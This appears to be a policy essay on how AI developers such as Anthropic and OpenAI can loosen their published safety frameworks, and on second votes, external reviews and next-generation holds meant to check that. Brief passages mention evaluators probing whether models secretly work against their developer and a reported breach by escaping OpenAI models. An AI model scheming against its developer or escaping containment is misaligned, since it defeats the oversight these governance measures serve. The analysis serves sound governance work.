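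Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of the August Risk Report and needs approval to publish. Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, is also new to the role, and Anthropic reserves the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports, according to another Reuters report, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* in The Indian Express. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, though Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing commercial ties like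 these.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models might secretly work against their developer. Transluce has six weeks to examine the company's alignment tests, and it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run and can set its own priorities there. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

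Mowshowitz thinks all four assessors are good choices, but he argues that their access is nothing like an employee's. They can't read the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. He also notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Reviewers with that scope have no reason to look at the Preparedness Framework or changes to it.

### An audit would pass a loosened policy

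Anthropic does have one outside review that concerns the RSP itself, in which a third party checks about once a year whether the company followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the results were good. Like the auditors in the White House accord, the reviewer would miss a loosening, because once Anthropic had dropped a promised test, releasing a model without it would comply with the policy.

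The embedded evaluators that Anthropic described when it announced the Accenture partnership are supposed to verify that the company is keeping its safety commitments, but this also does not prevent the company from reducing them.

State laws are beginning to require more. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act makes large developers publish and justify any material change to their frameworks within 30 days, but it doesn't require an outside review. Illinois's SB 315 provides for yearly audits from 2028. An auditor who only checks a company's conduct against its current framework will miss a loosening. To catch it, the auditor must also compare the framework with the previous year's and list every commitment that has disappeared, and even then may catch it up to a year late.

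As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and certification would help a developer defend itself in lawsuits over harm its models caused. These bodies would apply their own standards, so a developer that dropped a safeguard could lose its certificate even if its own framework allowed the change. That is closer to a check on loosening than an ordinary audit is, but a developer could still go without the certificate or look for a more lenient certifier. AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, would require auditors to enrol with the state and give the public a way to report their misconduct. It could improve reviews, but it would not give reviewers any power over a developer's policy.

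The November 2026 recommendations for California come from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. *Trust but Verify* (2026) argues that the state should trust developers to design their own risk practices while government bodies verify their claims, and that the state will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". More and better evaluators would help anyone drafting a second-vote rule, but the evaluators would still need a specific power to stop a change.

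A federal proposal comes closer to giving outside evaluators a veto. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs on a bill the company drafted for Congress. The Commerce Department could ask a federal court to block a model that had dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, and an independent evaluator's assessment would support the request. The judge would have the veto but would rule on one model at a time, and the developer's framework could stay as loose as before. Amodei's proposed principles for a law, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), also include auditing and embedded evaluators.

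### What should be fresh about the review

A rule that required only "a fresh external review" would be easy to satisfy. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August Risk Report on 20 October and 5 November 2026. If the board had first approved a loosening on 15 October and voted again on 10 November, it could have cited two new reviews by a respected evaluator, even if neither had mentioned the change.

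The review therefore has to answer a new question, which is whether the company can safely give up this particular commitment. It also needs some evidence that the directors did not have at the first vote, or the reviewer may only be giving a second opinion on management's own file. Requiring a new reviewer might also help, because someone who has worked with a company for years may be too comfortable to object. Financial auditing offers a way to test this, because several countries have required companies to change their audit firm after a fixed number of years.

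Since 1975, Italy has required companies to change auditors after at most nine years. Cameran and colleagues (2015) compared Italian companies in the years before and after a forced change. The new auditors worked about 17% more hours than expected but charged about 16% less than their predecessors, then recovered the discount through higher fees. The quality of reported earnings was lower in the first three years with a new auditor than in later years, which suggests that new auditors need time to understand a client.

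Spain had a similar rule from 1988 to 1995. Ruiz-Barbadillo and colleagues (2009) studied how often auditors of companies in financial trouble warned that the business might not survive. This is the kind of warning a client least wants, so it is a good test of independence. Auditors were no more likely to give it while the rule existed than after its repeal. South Korea also required rotation for several years from 2006, and Kwon, Lim and Simnett (2014) found that audit hours and fees rose without a significant change in quality.

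Evidence from China is more encouraging, although the rule there rotates the individual partners in charge of an audit, not the firm. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) had unusual data showing companies' accounts before and after auditors corrected them. Auditors made corrections more often in a new partner's first year and in the departing partner's last year. The most likely explanation for the second effect is that partners take more care when they know a colleague will soon look over their work. A developer could get some of that benefit just by telling each reviewer that another will re-examine its conclusions later.

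Accounting has detailed standards that push auditors toward the same answer, and AI evaluation has hardly any. Two AI reviewers may therefore disagree more often than two accountants, which makes the choice of reviewer more important. If the company makes that choice, requiring a new reviewer could help whoever proposed the change. Lennox (2000) estimated what audit reports British companies would have received had they made the opposite decision about switching auditors. He concluded that companies were successfully shopping for favourable opinions.

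Suppose each qualified reviewer has an 80% chance of refusing to certify a particular loosening. If a company can quietly approach three of them, there is a 49% chance that at least one will agree, and with five the chance rises to 67%. A rule can prevent this by making the first refusal final for that proposal, or it can at least require the company to disclose everyone it asked.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that changing who appoints the reviewer can make a large difference. Factories there had to hire and pay auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo and colleagues (2013) gave some factories randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might recheck their readings. Under the ordinary system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. The randomly assigned auditors were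 about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the limit, and their factories cut pollution. The experiment changed the assignment, payment and checking together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

These studies give little reason to make a developer change reviewers each time it loosens its policy. METR had worked with Anthropic on earlier reviews and still criticised its February report. Letting the Trust choose the reviewer and excluding anyone who helped design the proposed change would be more useful.

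### What a review of a loosening would examine

Under the RSP, external reviewers already assess whether a Risk Report contains enough information and whether its reasoning is sound, and they say where they disagree with it and what would reduce the risks further. Reviewers of a loosening could answer much the same questions about the commitment the company wants to remove, the risk it covered, the commitment's replacement, and the evidence that the replacement is good enough.

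Suppose a developer has promised to let biologists test whether each new model could help someone make weapons, and now wants to use an automated test instead. The reviewer would begin by examining the exact wording of the promise and how it had worked in practice. If the biologists had delayed two releases by finding problems that other tests missed, the promise had been useful. If they had never found anything new, it might be a burdensome formality, or the models might not yet have been dangerous enough for it to matter.

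Next, the reviewer would work out which route to harm the biologists were checking for. An automated test with hundreds of factual questions could measure a model's knowledge very well and still miss something a biologist might notice, such as the model's ability to patiently correct a beginner's failed experiment. In the proposal, the developer should either show which other safeguard covers that route or acknowledge that there is none.

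For the evidence, the reviewer could have the developer run both methods on the same models. Some of these should be models that researchers have deliberately trained to have the dangerous skill, because otherwise nobody knows what the right answer is. If the automated test catches all ten of these, that sounds impressive, but a test that misses a quarter of dangerous models would still catch ten in a row about 6% of the time. A test that misses 5% of them would catch 59 in a row slightly less than 5% of the time, since

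0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048.

The new test must catch about 59 dangerous models in a row before the developer can claim, with the usual 95% confidence, that it misses fewer than one in twenty. That claim would cover only models like the ones in the trial. Few developers could afford to build 59 such models, which is a reason for the reviewer to say how uncertain its conclusion is.

The reviewer should also talk to the staff who ran the old test, because they know its weaknesses and may know why management really wants to drop it. A company can make this difficult. Under OpenAI's agreement with Apollo, Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

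Staff may be reluctant to talk to reviewers anyway. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for mishandling sensitive information, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC article. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. A rule could protect employees who answer a reviewer's questions, but they would be hard to convince soon after a dispute like that.

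### Too few reviewers, and all of them need access

The most serious practical objection is that hardly anyone could do this work. CNBC's article describes a handful of small groups, most of them nonprofits. A single group, METR, is reviewing Anthropic's Risk Reports, working inside Anthropic, and assessing OpenAI's largest training run. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said of METR's role at Anthropic that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He contrasted them with the teams of resident examiners at large banks, whose staff rotate.

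The field is also closely connected. *Trust but Verify* lists Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, now one of Anthropic's trustees, and an employee of Transluce among its authors. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Some conflicts of interest are unavoidable in such a small group, and strict rules against them can make the shortage worse. In their negotiations with evaluators, the companies discussed barring people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets, but it would also divide the few qualified people among the companies.

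Reviewers need the developers' cooperation too. An evaluator can't study an unreleased model unless the company gives it access, and a group that refuses a certificate may worry about losing that access. In 2024, *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explained that METR had no formal arrangements or access commitments with AI companies, only informal pilots. METR has more in place now, but the companies still provide access voluntarily.

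One reply is that reviewing a loosening is a much smaller job than auditing a company. The reviewer has one commitment to consider, and the developer can prepare the evidence in advance. Most new versions of a framework contain few loosenings, if any. A team of three or four might finish in a month if the developer gave them what they needed.

More funding can increase the number of reviewers, although training them takes time. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion on evaluation over five years. If developers paid into a common fund and someone else assigned the reviewers, as in Gujarat, a group that refused to issue one certificate would still get other work. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute don't depend on developers' fees, but they also often need permission to test a model before its release.

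Access is easier to secure in advance. A developer could sign a multi-year agreement that guarantees the reviewer access to the relevant models, test results and staff whenever the developer proposes a loosening, and that only the Trust can end early. If the developer then withheld something important, the reviewer could refuse the certificate and the old commitment would stay in place, so the developer would have a reason to provide access.

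The same rule could force a developer to keep a broken test for months because the only qualified reviewers were busy elsewhere. The Trust could be allowed to waive the review in such cases if it published its reasons. But the trustees would then decide without the technical help the review was meant to provide, and a developer that wanted to avoid review would have some reason to propose loosening its policy when evaluators were busiest.

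## Holding the change until the next model generation

A developer that can't find a free reviewer could tie the change to its regular training of new models. Under a next-generation rule, the board can adopt a loosening at any time, but the looser terms apply only to later models. Every model the company has already trained, is training or has scheduled keeps the old commitments for as long as it is in use.

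Suppose a board votes in March to drop its promise that biologists will test each model. The company has one model on sale, a second in training and a third scheduled for autumn. While the change is on hold, the biologists still test the second and third. The company can first skip the tests on a fourth model, which nobody had planned in March.

Like the Twenty-seventh Amendment, this rule delays a change without requiring a second vote, but the delay lasts until there is a new model instead of until an election.

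### What the wait achieves

A next-generation rule separates a loosening from the launch that prompted it more thoroughly than a fixed waiting period can. Under a 60-day wait, a company with a finished model could postpone the launch by 60 days and release it on the looser terms. Under the next-generation rule, postponing the launch wouldn't help, because the company would have to train another model to use the looser terms.

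Waiting also gives the company time to learn from at least one more model. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that the model had found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but had not built a complete working attack by itself, so it fell short of the Critical level in cybersecurity. If OpenAI had relaxed its cyber safeguards that week because of this result, a hold would have kept the old safeguards on Astra, which came out ten weeks later and so was almost certainly already in training. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 47.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol 73.5% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a software flaw into an attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 100%, which would have given OpenAI good reason in September to reconsider the change.

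Most new models will provide less dramatic evidence. Take a director who thinks there is an 80% chance that a commitment is safe to drop. Suppose tests on one more model would reveal a problem 30% of the time if dropping it were unsafe, and raise a false alarm 5% of the time if it were safe. After an alarm, the director's confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.05) ÷ (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.4,

or 40%, which would probably change the vote. But 70% of unsafe changes would produce no alarm, and the director would become slightly more confident in them, at 84%. With three models the share that escaped would fall to about a third, if each model were an independent trial.

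The wait can also make a loosening more dangerous. Directors usually justify dropping a test with evidence about the models they have, perhaps that none is good enough at biology for the test to matter. The rule then keeps the test for those models and drops it for later ones, which are likely to be more capable, so the justification may be out of date by the time the change takes effect. Proposers might make a more careful case if they had to argue from the start about models that don't exist yet, but the rule alone doesn't require that.

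### What it leaves unchanged

The next-generation rule does badly on the five questions about who decides. Nobody new votes, so no selector is involved. Publishing the proposal early lets outsiders criticise it but not choose different deciders. Management sets the training schedule and names the models, so the proposer controls the event that triggers the change. If nobody does anything, the loosening takes effect.

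The rule can stop an exception written for one model, but a company that wants permanently weaker safeguards can simply wait.

### How long a generation lasts

The wait would have been short in 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) appeared on 23 April, and the announcement of GPT-5.6's general release followed on 9 July. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) dates the Astra rollout to 3 September. Forlini's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that launch on 24 July, and Reuters reported the launch of Opus 5.5 on 22 September. The table compares the gaps between releases with Sweden's nine months, taken here as 274 days.

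| Releases | Days between them | Share of nine months |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | 77 | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | 56 | 20% |
| Claude Opus 5 to Claude Opus 5.5 | 60 | 22% |

GPT-5.5 came only six weeks after GPT-5.4, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates* (Goldman, 2026). At the average of the two gaps between OpenAI releases in the table, a policy change would have to wait about four releases to match Sweden's nine months.

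These dates also depend on what counts as a release. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June, 13 days before general release. Counting from that preview shortens the first gap to 64 days and lengthens the second to 69. Astra's release also came in phases, starting with businesses.

Because the rule skips models already in progress, the wait would usually be longer than the gap between two releases. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that the models involved in the July breach of Hugging Face included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released. A loosening adopted when GPT-5.6 went on general release would not have applied to that stronger model if OpenAI had already begun training it.

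The length of the wait still depends on how fast the company releases models. On 18 November, 76 days after Astra's launch, OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra and said that its new safety requirements were slowing releases. So a developer that pauses releases for safety has to wait longer to loosen its policy than one that rushes. A loosening that speeds up releases would also shorten the wait for the next loosening.

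### What counts as a new generation

The simplest way to define a generation is by the model's name. OpenAI now uses the number to identify the generation, while Sol, Terra and Luna are size tiers that can advance at their own pace. By that standard, the step from 5.5 to 5.6 was a full generation. Techzine, a trade publication, calls naming conventions subjective and thinks GPT-5.6 was nothing like the jump to GPT-4 or to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 called the model "a new class of intelligence" in its subtitle and an "incremental but important step" in the section on cybersecurity. Anthropic's numbers are not a clear guide either. Its *Claude Opus 5.5* describes the model as 40% cheaper to run than Opus 5 and level on most work with Fable 5.1, a model from a different line.

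Defining "next model generation" too broadly lets the looser policy take effect early, while too strict a definition keeps the old commitment in place longer than anyone intended. Only the early change helps the proposer, so a drafter who is unsure should choose the stricter wording.

A better definition of a new generation requires a new pretraining run. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of text before later stages refine its skills and behaviour. Under this definition, a company can't retrain an existing model a little, give it a new number and claim the looser terms. But it could still start a small model after the vote and sell it under the same generation number as a large model that was already in training. The rule therefore has to depend on when each model's training started, rather than when its family's did.

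The company might also stop a training run the day before the vote and resume it the day after as a "new" one. To prevent this, the new model must not start from an older model's trained weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. The company could still use distillation, in which a fresh model learns to imitate an older one and picks up many of its abilities, so a distilled model should keep the older model's commitments.

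The pretraining test also misses big improvements from later stages of training. The advance in o1 came partly from training the model to work through problems step by step. A model improved that way without a new pretraining run wouldn't count as a new generation, so it would keep the old commitments. That mistake is safer than letting the looser policy take effect too soon.

A drafter could instead require a multiple of training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into a model. This makes the length of the wait predictable if compute grows steadily. If a developer's largest training run grows fourfold each year, a required multiple of k means a wait of

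12 × ln k ÷ ln 4 months.

Compute then doubles in six months and grows about 2.8 times in nine. If the developer's compute grew tenfold a year instead, it would grow 2.8 times in less than five and a half months.

The rule has to compare the new model with the largest one the developer has ever trained. Otherwise the developer could train a tiny model, then one with three times the compute, and satisfy the rule even though both are much smaller than its flagship. The rule also has to specify whether compute includes later training, failed experiments and the compute used to generate training data. OpenAI already has to count compute for legal purposes, because its Frontier Governance Framework relies on legal compute thresholds, although its Preparedness Framework does not. Outsiders would still need a reviewer to check the numbers. Smaller models may never reach the multiple, however capable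 they become, so the old commitments could apply to them indefinitely.

Capability thresholds are a poor way to mark a new generation, though they look more relevant to safety. If a generation began when a model reached the next danger level in the framework, Astra would have started one by reaching Critical, and any loosening on hold would have applied first to the most dangerous model OpenAI had yet assessed. OpenAI also decides for itself whether a model has reached a level. In August it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical, and by 1 September, after more tests, it had concluded that Astra was.

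General benchmarks avoid that problem, but the company can choose a favourable one. GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.5 by about 26 points on ExploitBench but by only one point on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Models can also reach a benchmark's maximum score. Astra has done so on ExploitBench, so no later model can show a gain on it.

A minimum time is the hardest condition to manipulate, because its length doesn't depend on how a company labels its models. Combined with the pretraining test, it gives a fairly simple rule: the looser terms apply only to a model whose pretraining began at least six months after the company published the change. Nobody then has to prove which models management had "scheduled" in March, a category the company could keep small by leaving launch dates off its plans.

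Under this version, a company could still approve several loosenings when no launch is near and few people are paying attention, and keep them until they become useful. If each approval expired after about 18 months unless the company had applied the change to a new model, it couldn't build up a stock of approvals.

### Models that never leave the building

A developer can use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. During internal testing of GPT-5.6, OpenAI's active researchers generated more than twice as much output per day as they ever had with GPT-5.5. One developer told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys companies' safety practices, that it had completed its external safety tests only after deploying the model widely inside the company. A company's staff may therefore already depend on a model by the time outside testers finish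 with it.

The July breach shows why it matters whether a next-generation rule covers models before public release. In Transformer's article, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compares the breach to a new aircraft that crashes during a test flight and lands on people who weren't passengers. If the rule covered models only once they were publicly released, a loosening could apply immediately to everything the company does with a model before then.

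Since July, OpenAI has held that it should train frontier models without live internet access. Suppose its next framework made that a commitment and the company later wanted to drop it. A rule based on release date would be useless, because the commitment concerns training. A rule based on the date of internal deployment would still let the company connect the current training run to the internet on the day of the vote. Only a rule based on when training began would keep the commitment in place for that run.

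So the version of the framework in force when a model's pretraining starts should apply to that model through training, internal use and release, except that any tightening would take effect immediately. Under this rule, a company would also gain nothing by quickly training an internal-only model and calling it the intervening generation.

Some commitments are not tied to a particular model. In July, Anthropic changed which employees may read unredacted Risk Reports. That change applied to the whole company, and one report can cover several models. A loosening of that kind needs an ordinary waiting period, perhaps the same six months.

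The company would also have to run two versions of its framework at once. Staff would need to know which tests each model still required, and an auditor would need a public list matching models to versions. This is tolerable with two or three versions but could get confusing if the policy changed as often as Anthropic's did in 2026.

### Voting once the results are in

Waiting for the next model generation produces new evidence but doesn't require anyone to look at it. In the earlier example, the director whose confidence fell to 40% would have to call for a new vote and win a majority to stop a change that was already scheduled. If the loosening needed a second vote after the new model's tests, it would fail unless enough people still supported it.

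If the company holds that vote when test results for a new model arrive, it has a finished, expensive model waiting for release, which is the pressure the rule was supposed to remove. The tested model should therefore launch under the old commitments whatever the outcome, and a yes vote should apply only to models whose pretraining begins after the second vote.

For example, if the board first votes in March to drop the biologists' tests, the company's next major model would go through both those tests and the automated test that would replace them, and the company would publish the comparison before the second vote. The evidence should come from the most capable model trained since the first vote, so that the company can't choose a small, harmless model for the trial.

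Who casts the second vote still matters, because the original directors would have an interest in cheaper releases regardless of the test results. Anthropic could give the vote to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and OpenAI could give it to its safety committee.

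## Writing the second-vote rule

Even when the right people cast the second vote, a proposer who controls the calendar, the wording or the count can still push through a looser policy. A drafter therefore has choices to make about the first vote, publication, the intervening event, the second vote, and how the change takes effect or lapses.

### The first vote and the published text

The first vote should approve exact wording, because those who vote second need a fixed text to accept or refuse. A board that approves only a plan to revise the policy leaves management to write the important part later.

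The board should also vote on each loosening separately. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists five changes that took effect together in July. One let the company show unredacted Risk Reports to fewer staff, and another required it to disclose when it redacts the public version. If that update had needed a second vote, anyone who wanted the disclosure requirement but not the narrower access would have had to accept or reject both. With separate votes, the disclosure requirement could start at once and only the loosening would wait.

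The company then publishes the old wording, the new wording and its reasons. It could list pending proposals in the layout of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), which records changes after they are made. That page keeps the earlier text of each goal that Anthropic has completed or meaningfully changed, with the date it set the goal.

A complete rewrite needs more explanation than a marked-up comparison can give. The version history on Anthropic's website links to such a comparison for versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 but not for 3.0, the February rewrite, where the old and new documents are too different for one to help readers much. For a rewrite, the company should list every old commitment and state whether the new text keeps, weakens or drops it.

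Some wording, such as details of how a company protects its models from theft, may be too sensitive to publish. The company can mark the omission in the public text and give the full version to the selector and the reviewer.

### The event and who certifies it

A scheduled event, such as an annual election of directors, has a date that nobody picked to suit the proposal, although the proposer can still choose when to hold the first vote. The wait can also be long. If proposals arise at random times of year and the company must publish each one at least 60 days before the election, the wait ranges from 60 to 425 days and averages about eight months, during which the company may have to keep running a broken test.

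An election called for this purpose can take place as soon as the 60 days are over. Whoever calls it could pick a convenient moment, so the selector rather than the proposer should call it. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could hold an extra election whenever a loosening is pending.

Someone also has to confirm that the event happened. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI, describes Dario Amodei announcing a delay of at least six weeks and promising to extend it if he isn't satisfied with safety progress by January. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post on the personal blog Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. It also notes that the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a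 false statement carries legal risk.

A drafter can borrow that feature by requiring a dated public filing for each step. Choosing an event that leaves its own record is better still. Outsiders can check whether an election of directors took place, but they can't easily check a company's claim that it has finished an internal review.

### The second voters

A rule could require a fixed number of new members, say two, or link the number to the first vote's tally. Directors can manipulate a number based on the tally, though it seems more precise. For example, reversing a 5–2 vote takes two new opponents. If one of the five supporters abstains, the tally becomes 4–2 and the required number falls to one, and the abstainer can still vote yes the second time.

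Both versions count newcomers regardless of who chose them. A simpler rule is the double majority suggested earlier for Anthropic, which requires a majority of the whole board and a majority of the directors whom the outside selector has elected or re-elected since publication. Suppose, as before, that Anthropic's three other directors favour a loosening and each of the Trust's four has an 80% chance of opposing it. An ordinary majority vote would block the change 41% of the time. If the change also needed support from three of the Trust's four directors, the chance of blocking it would rise to 97%. A harmless change that each of the four had only a 10% chance of opposing would still pass about 95% of the time.

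The second vote is a yes or no on the text as published. If the voters want any correction, however small, the corrected text goes back to the first vote.

The rule should set a deadline for the second vote, and the change should lapse if the vote isn't held by then. Otherwise a proposer could delay the second vote until the board was friendlier. The rule should also stop the company from proposing the same loosening again for a year. Without that limit, a change with a 3% chance of passing would have about a 31% chance of passing at least once in twelve monthly attempts, if each attempt were independent.

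If a confirmed loosening concerns models, it should apply only to models whose pretraining begins after the second vote. In an emergency, the selector could agree to suspend a commitment for up to 30 days. The suspension would be published immediately, and the old text would return automatically when it ended.

### Combining events

Requiring two events makes sense if they contribute different things. A fresh external review provides technical knowledge, and a vote by directors whom management did not choose gives the decision to different people. If the rule required only the review, the original majority could ignore its findings. Directors voting without a review might have to rely on management's account of the tests.

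If the reviewer also had a veto and wrongly refused 10% of harmless changes, the share of harmless changes that failed would rise from about 5% to about 15%. A published opinion gives the directors the same information and leaves the decision to them.

Adding more events achieves much less if they share a selector. Suppose Meta required an annual meeting, a new director and a changed board committee before the second vote. Mark Zuckerberg's votes would decide the meeting, and the board he elects would fill the vacancy and appoint the committee. If three unrelated selectors each had a 10% chance of producing a body that refused the loosening, there would be a 27% chance that at least one body refused. With Zuckerberg controlling all three, the chance would stay close to 10%, and the extra events would mostly add time.

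In Anthropic's version, one body would also control both the review and the vote, since the Trust would approve the reviewer and elect the directors. This arrangement would still take the decision away from management. But if the founders and employees overruled the Trust, both protections could be lost at once. If a government body chose the reviewer instead, the two protections would not both depend on the Trust.

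### How the rule can fail

| Failure | How it shows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The company presents a loosening as a clarification | Someone can name a case that the old text covered and the new text doesn't | The selector classifies changes, and doubtful ones count as loosenings |
| The board adds seats before the second vote | Company filings announce extra directors while a proposal is pending | Only seats that existed at the first vote count |
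| Someone alters the text between the votes | The confirmed wording differs from the published wording | Any difference restarts the process |
| The board repeals the rule by one ordinary vote | A new version of the policy omits the rule, perhaps alongside a loosening | Repeal counts as a loosening, and the rule sits where the board can't change it alone |
| The company moves a commitment to another document | The safety framework shrinks while a roadmap or compliance document grows | Moving a commitment to a document that is easier to change counts as a loosening |

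A company can in good faith present a loosening as a clarification. In April 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research, which had referred to compressing two years of progress into one. That could mean that AI capabilities would improve twice as fast or that researchers would become twice as productive. Anthropic chose the first reading, which sets a threshold that is probably harder to reach because, as Anthropic points out, doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. Anyone who had relied on the second reading lost a trigger that would probably have come sooner.

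Anthropic presents this in its version history as a clearer definition that didn't significantly change the policy, but in the policy's own change log it acknowledges "some substantive changes" that better reflect what it had intended. Outsiders can't check what a company intended, so the rule should treat a change as a loosening if a reasonable reader could have thought that the old text required something the new text doesn't.

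The Trust would be a better judge of whether a change loosens the policy than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who helps to propose changes and also interprets the policy. The Trust should also classify any new interpretation that reduces what the company has to do, because otherwise the officer could weaken a commitment without changing its text.

### Where the rule could sit

| Place | Who can change it | Who can enforce it |
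|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Whoever approves the framework | Mostly public opinion, or a regulator if the law covers the document |
| Board resolution | The board | Almost nobody outside the board |
| Bylaws | Shareholders, and usually the board too | Shareholders, in court |
| Charter | The board and shareholders together | Shareholders, in court |
| Agreement with a regulator | The company and the regulator together | The regulator, in court |

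The safety framework is the easiest place to start, and the law may make it partly enforceable. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish under it, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But Anthropic meets its legal duties through separate documents, including a Frontier Compliance Framework, so the law might not cover a second-vote rule that appeared only in the RSP. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz relays policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that the compliance framework is weaker and contains nothing binding on the internal use of models. Putting the rule in both documents would help, though the company could still delete it from both.

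A board resolution gives even less protection, because the board can repeal it at its next meeting and the public may never know it existed.

Bylaws are stronger. Delaware allows them to require more than a simple majority for board decisions, and its Supreme Court accepted in 2008 that they can regulate how directors reach a decision. But a bylaw can't force directors to breach their duties, and at most companies the board can amend the bylaws too.

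The charter is the best place within the company for the rule because it can give some directors a special vote, which is needed if the Trust's directors are to have their own majority. If a charter requires a larger vote than the law does, Delaware law requires that same larger vote to remove the requirement. This protection is important at Anthropic because the founders hold 50.1% of general votes. Without it, a bare majority of the board could propose deleting the rule and the founders could pass the amendment. The charter should therefore also require the Trust's consent to delete the rule, and any power to overrule the Trust should be subject to the same notice period.

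Shareholders can sue to enforce a charter, but few would sue over a loosening that raised the share price. The Trust is the exception, because it holds a share with no economic value and should be able to go to court as a shareholder.

An agreement with a regulator gives someone outside the company the power to enforce it. OpenAI's 2025 commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware are an example. Both officials are elected, so this is the only one of the five places that gives ordinary voters even an indirect say. However, a new attorney general might waive the rule or use it as political leverage.

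A law could impose the same procedure on every developer. Amodei describes Anthropic's recent safety measures as voluntary first steps that the company hopes to "formalize over time", but he has not proposed a special procedure for changing a safety framework.

### The case for flexibility

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause and gave three reasons. First, it had found the danger thresholds much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A laboratory trial was inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the safeguards planned for more capable models might be impossible for one company to provide. RAND, a research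 institute, judged that meeting its own highest security standard was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the future safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought that would undermine the policy.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues more generally in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that a firm commitment helps prevent mistakes if the company predicted the future correctly, but otherwise makes it harder to do the right thing. He adds that staff who consider a safeguard unreasonable may follow its wording but ignore its purpose, and their irritation can turn them against safety work in general. He worries, for example, that Anthropic neglected ordinary security improvements because its old policy prioritized protecting its models' weights. Karnofsky thinks it should be "hard to change good policies for bad reasons", but a second-vote rule would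 slow down good changes too.

GovAI prefers candour based on a comparison of three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind its competitors. It could have kept the promise and relied on its escape clause, which would have rewarded it for arguing that it added little to the overall risk. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and add other measures, which GovAI thought was the best option.

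A second-vote rule still allows a company to take the third option, but it has to persuade someone else first. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year before Anthropic published it, so Anthropic could probably have waited another 60 to 120 days. A company can also announce on the day of the first vote that it doesn't expect to keep a promise, but while the proposal is pending it would have to keep the promise or openly admit breaking it. GovAI suggested that Anthropic could make more commitments about procedure, such as requiring the board's approval before deploying models above a certain capability level, because these add relatively little burden and increase accountability.

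The delay also protects people who relied on the old promise. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many had relied on it when making important decisions. They might include employees who chose to work at the company because of its safety policy. With a few months' notice, they could object before the company dropped the promise.

The worry that such a rule would discourage companies from making commitments at all is harder to answer. Karnofsky writes that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first policy if he had thought about later changes the way his critics do. He helped develop the idea of these policies, so this is good evidence of how at least one drafter would react. A company's lawyers might likewise go through a draft framework and remove every promise that would be hard to withdraw.

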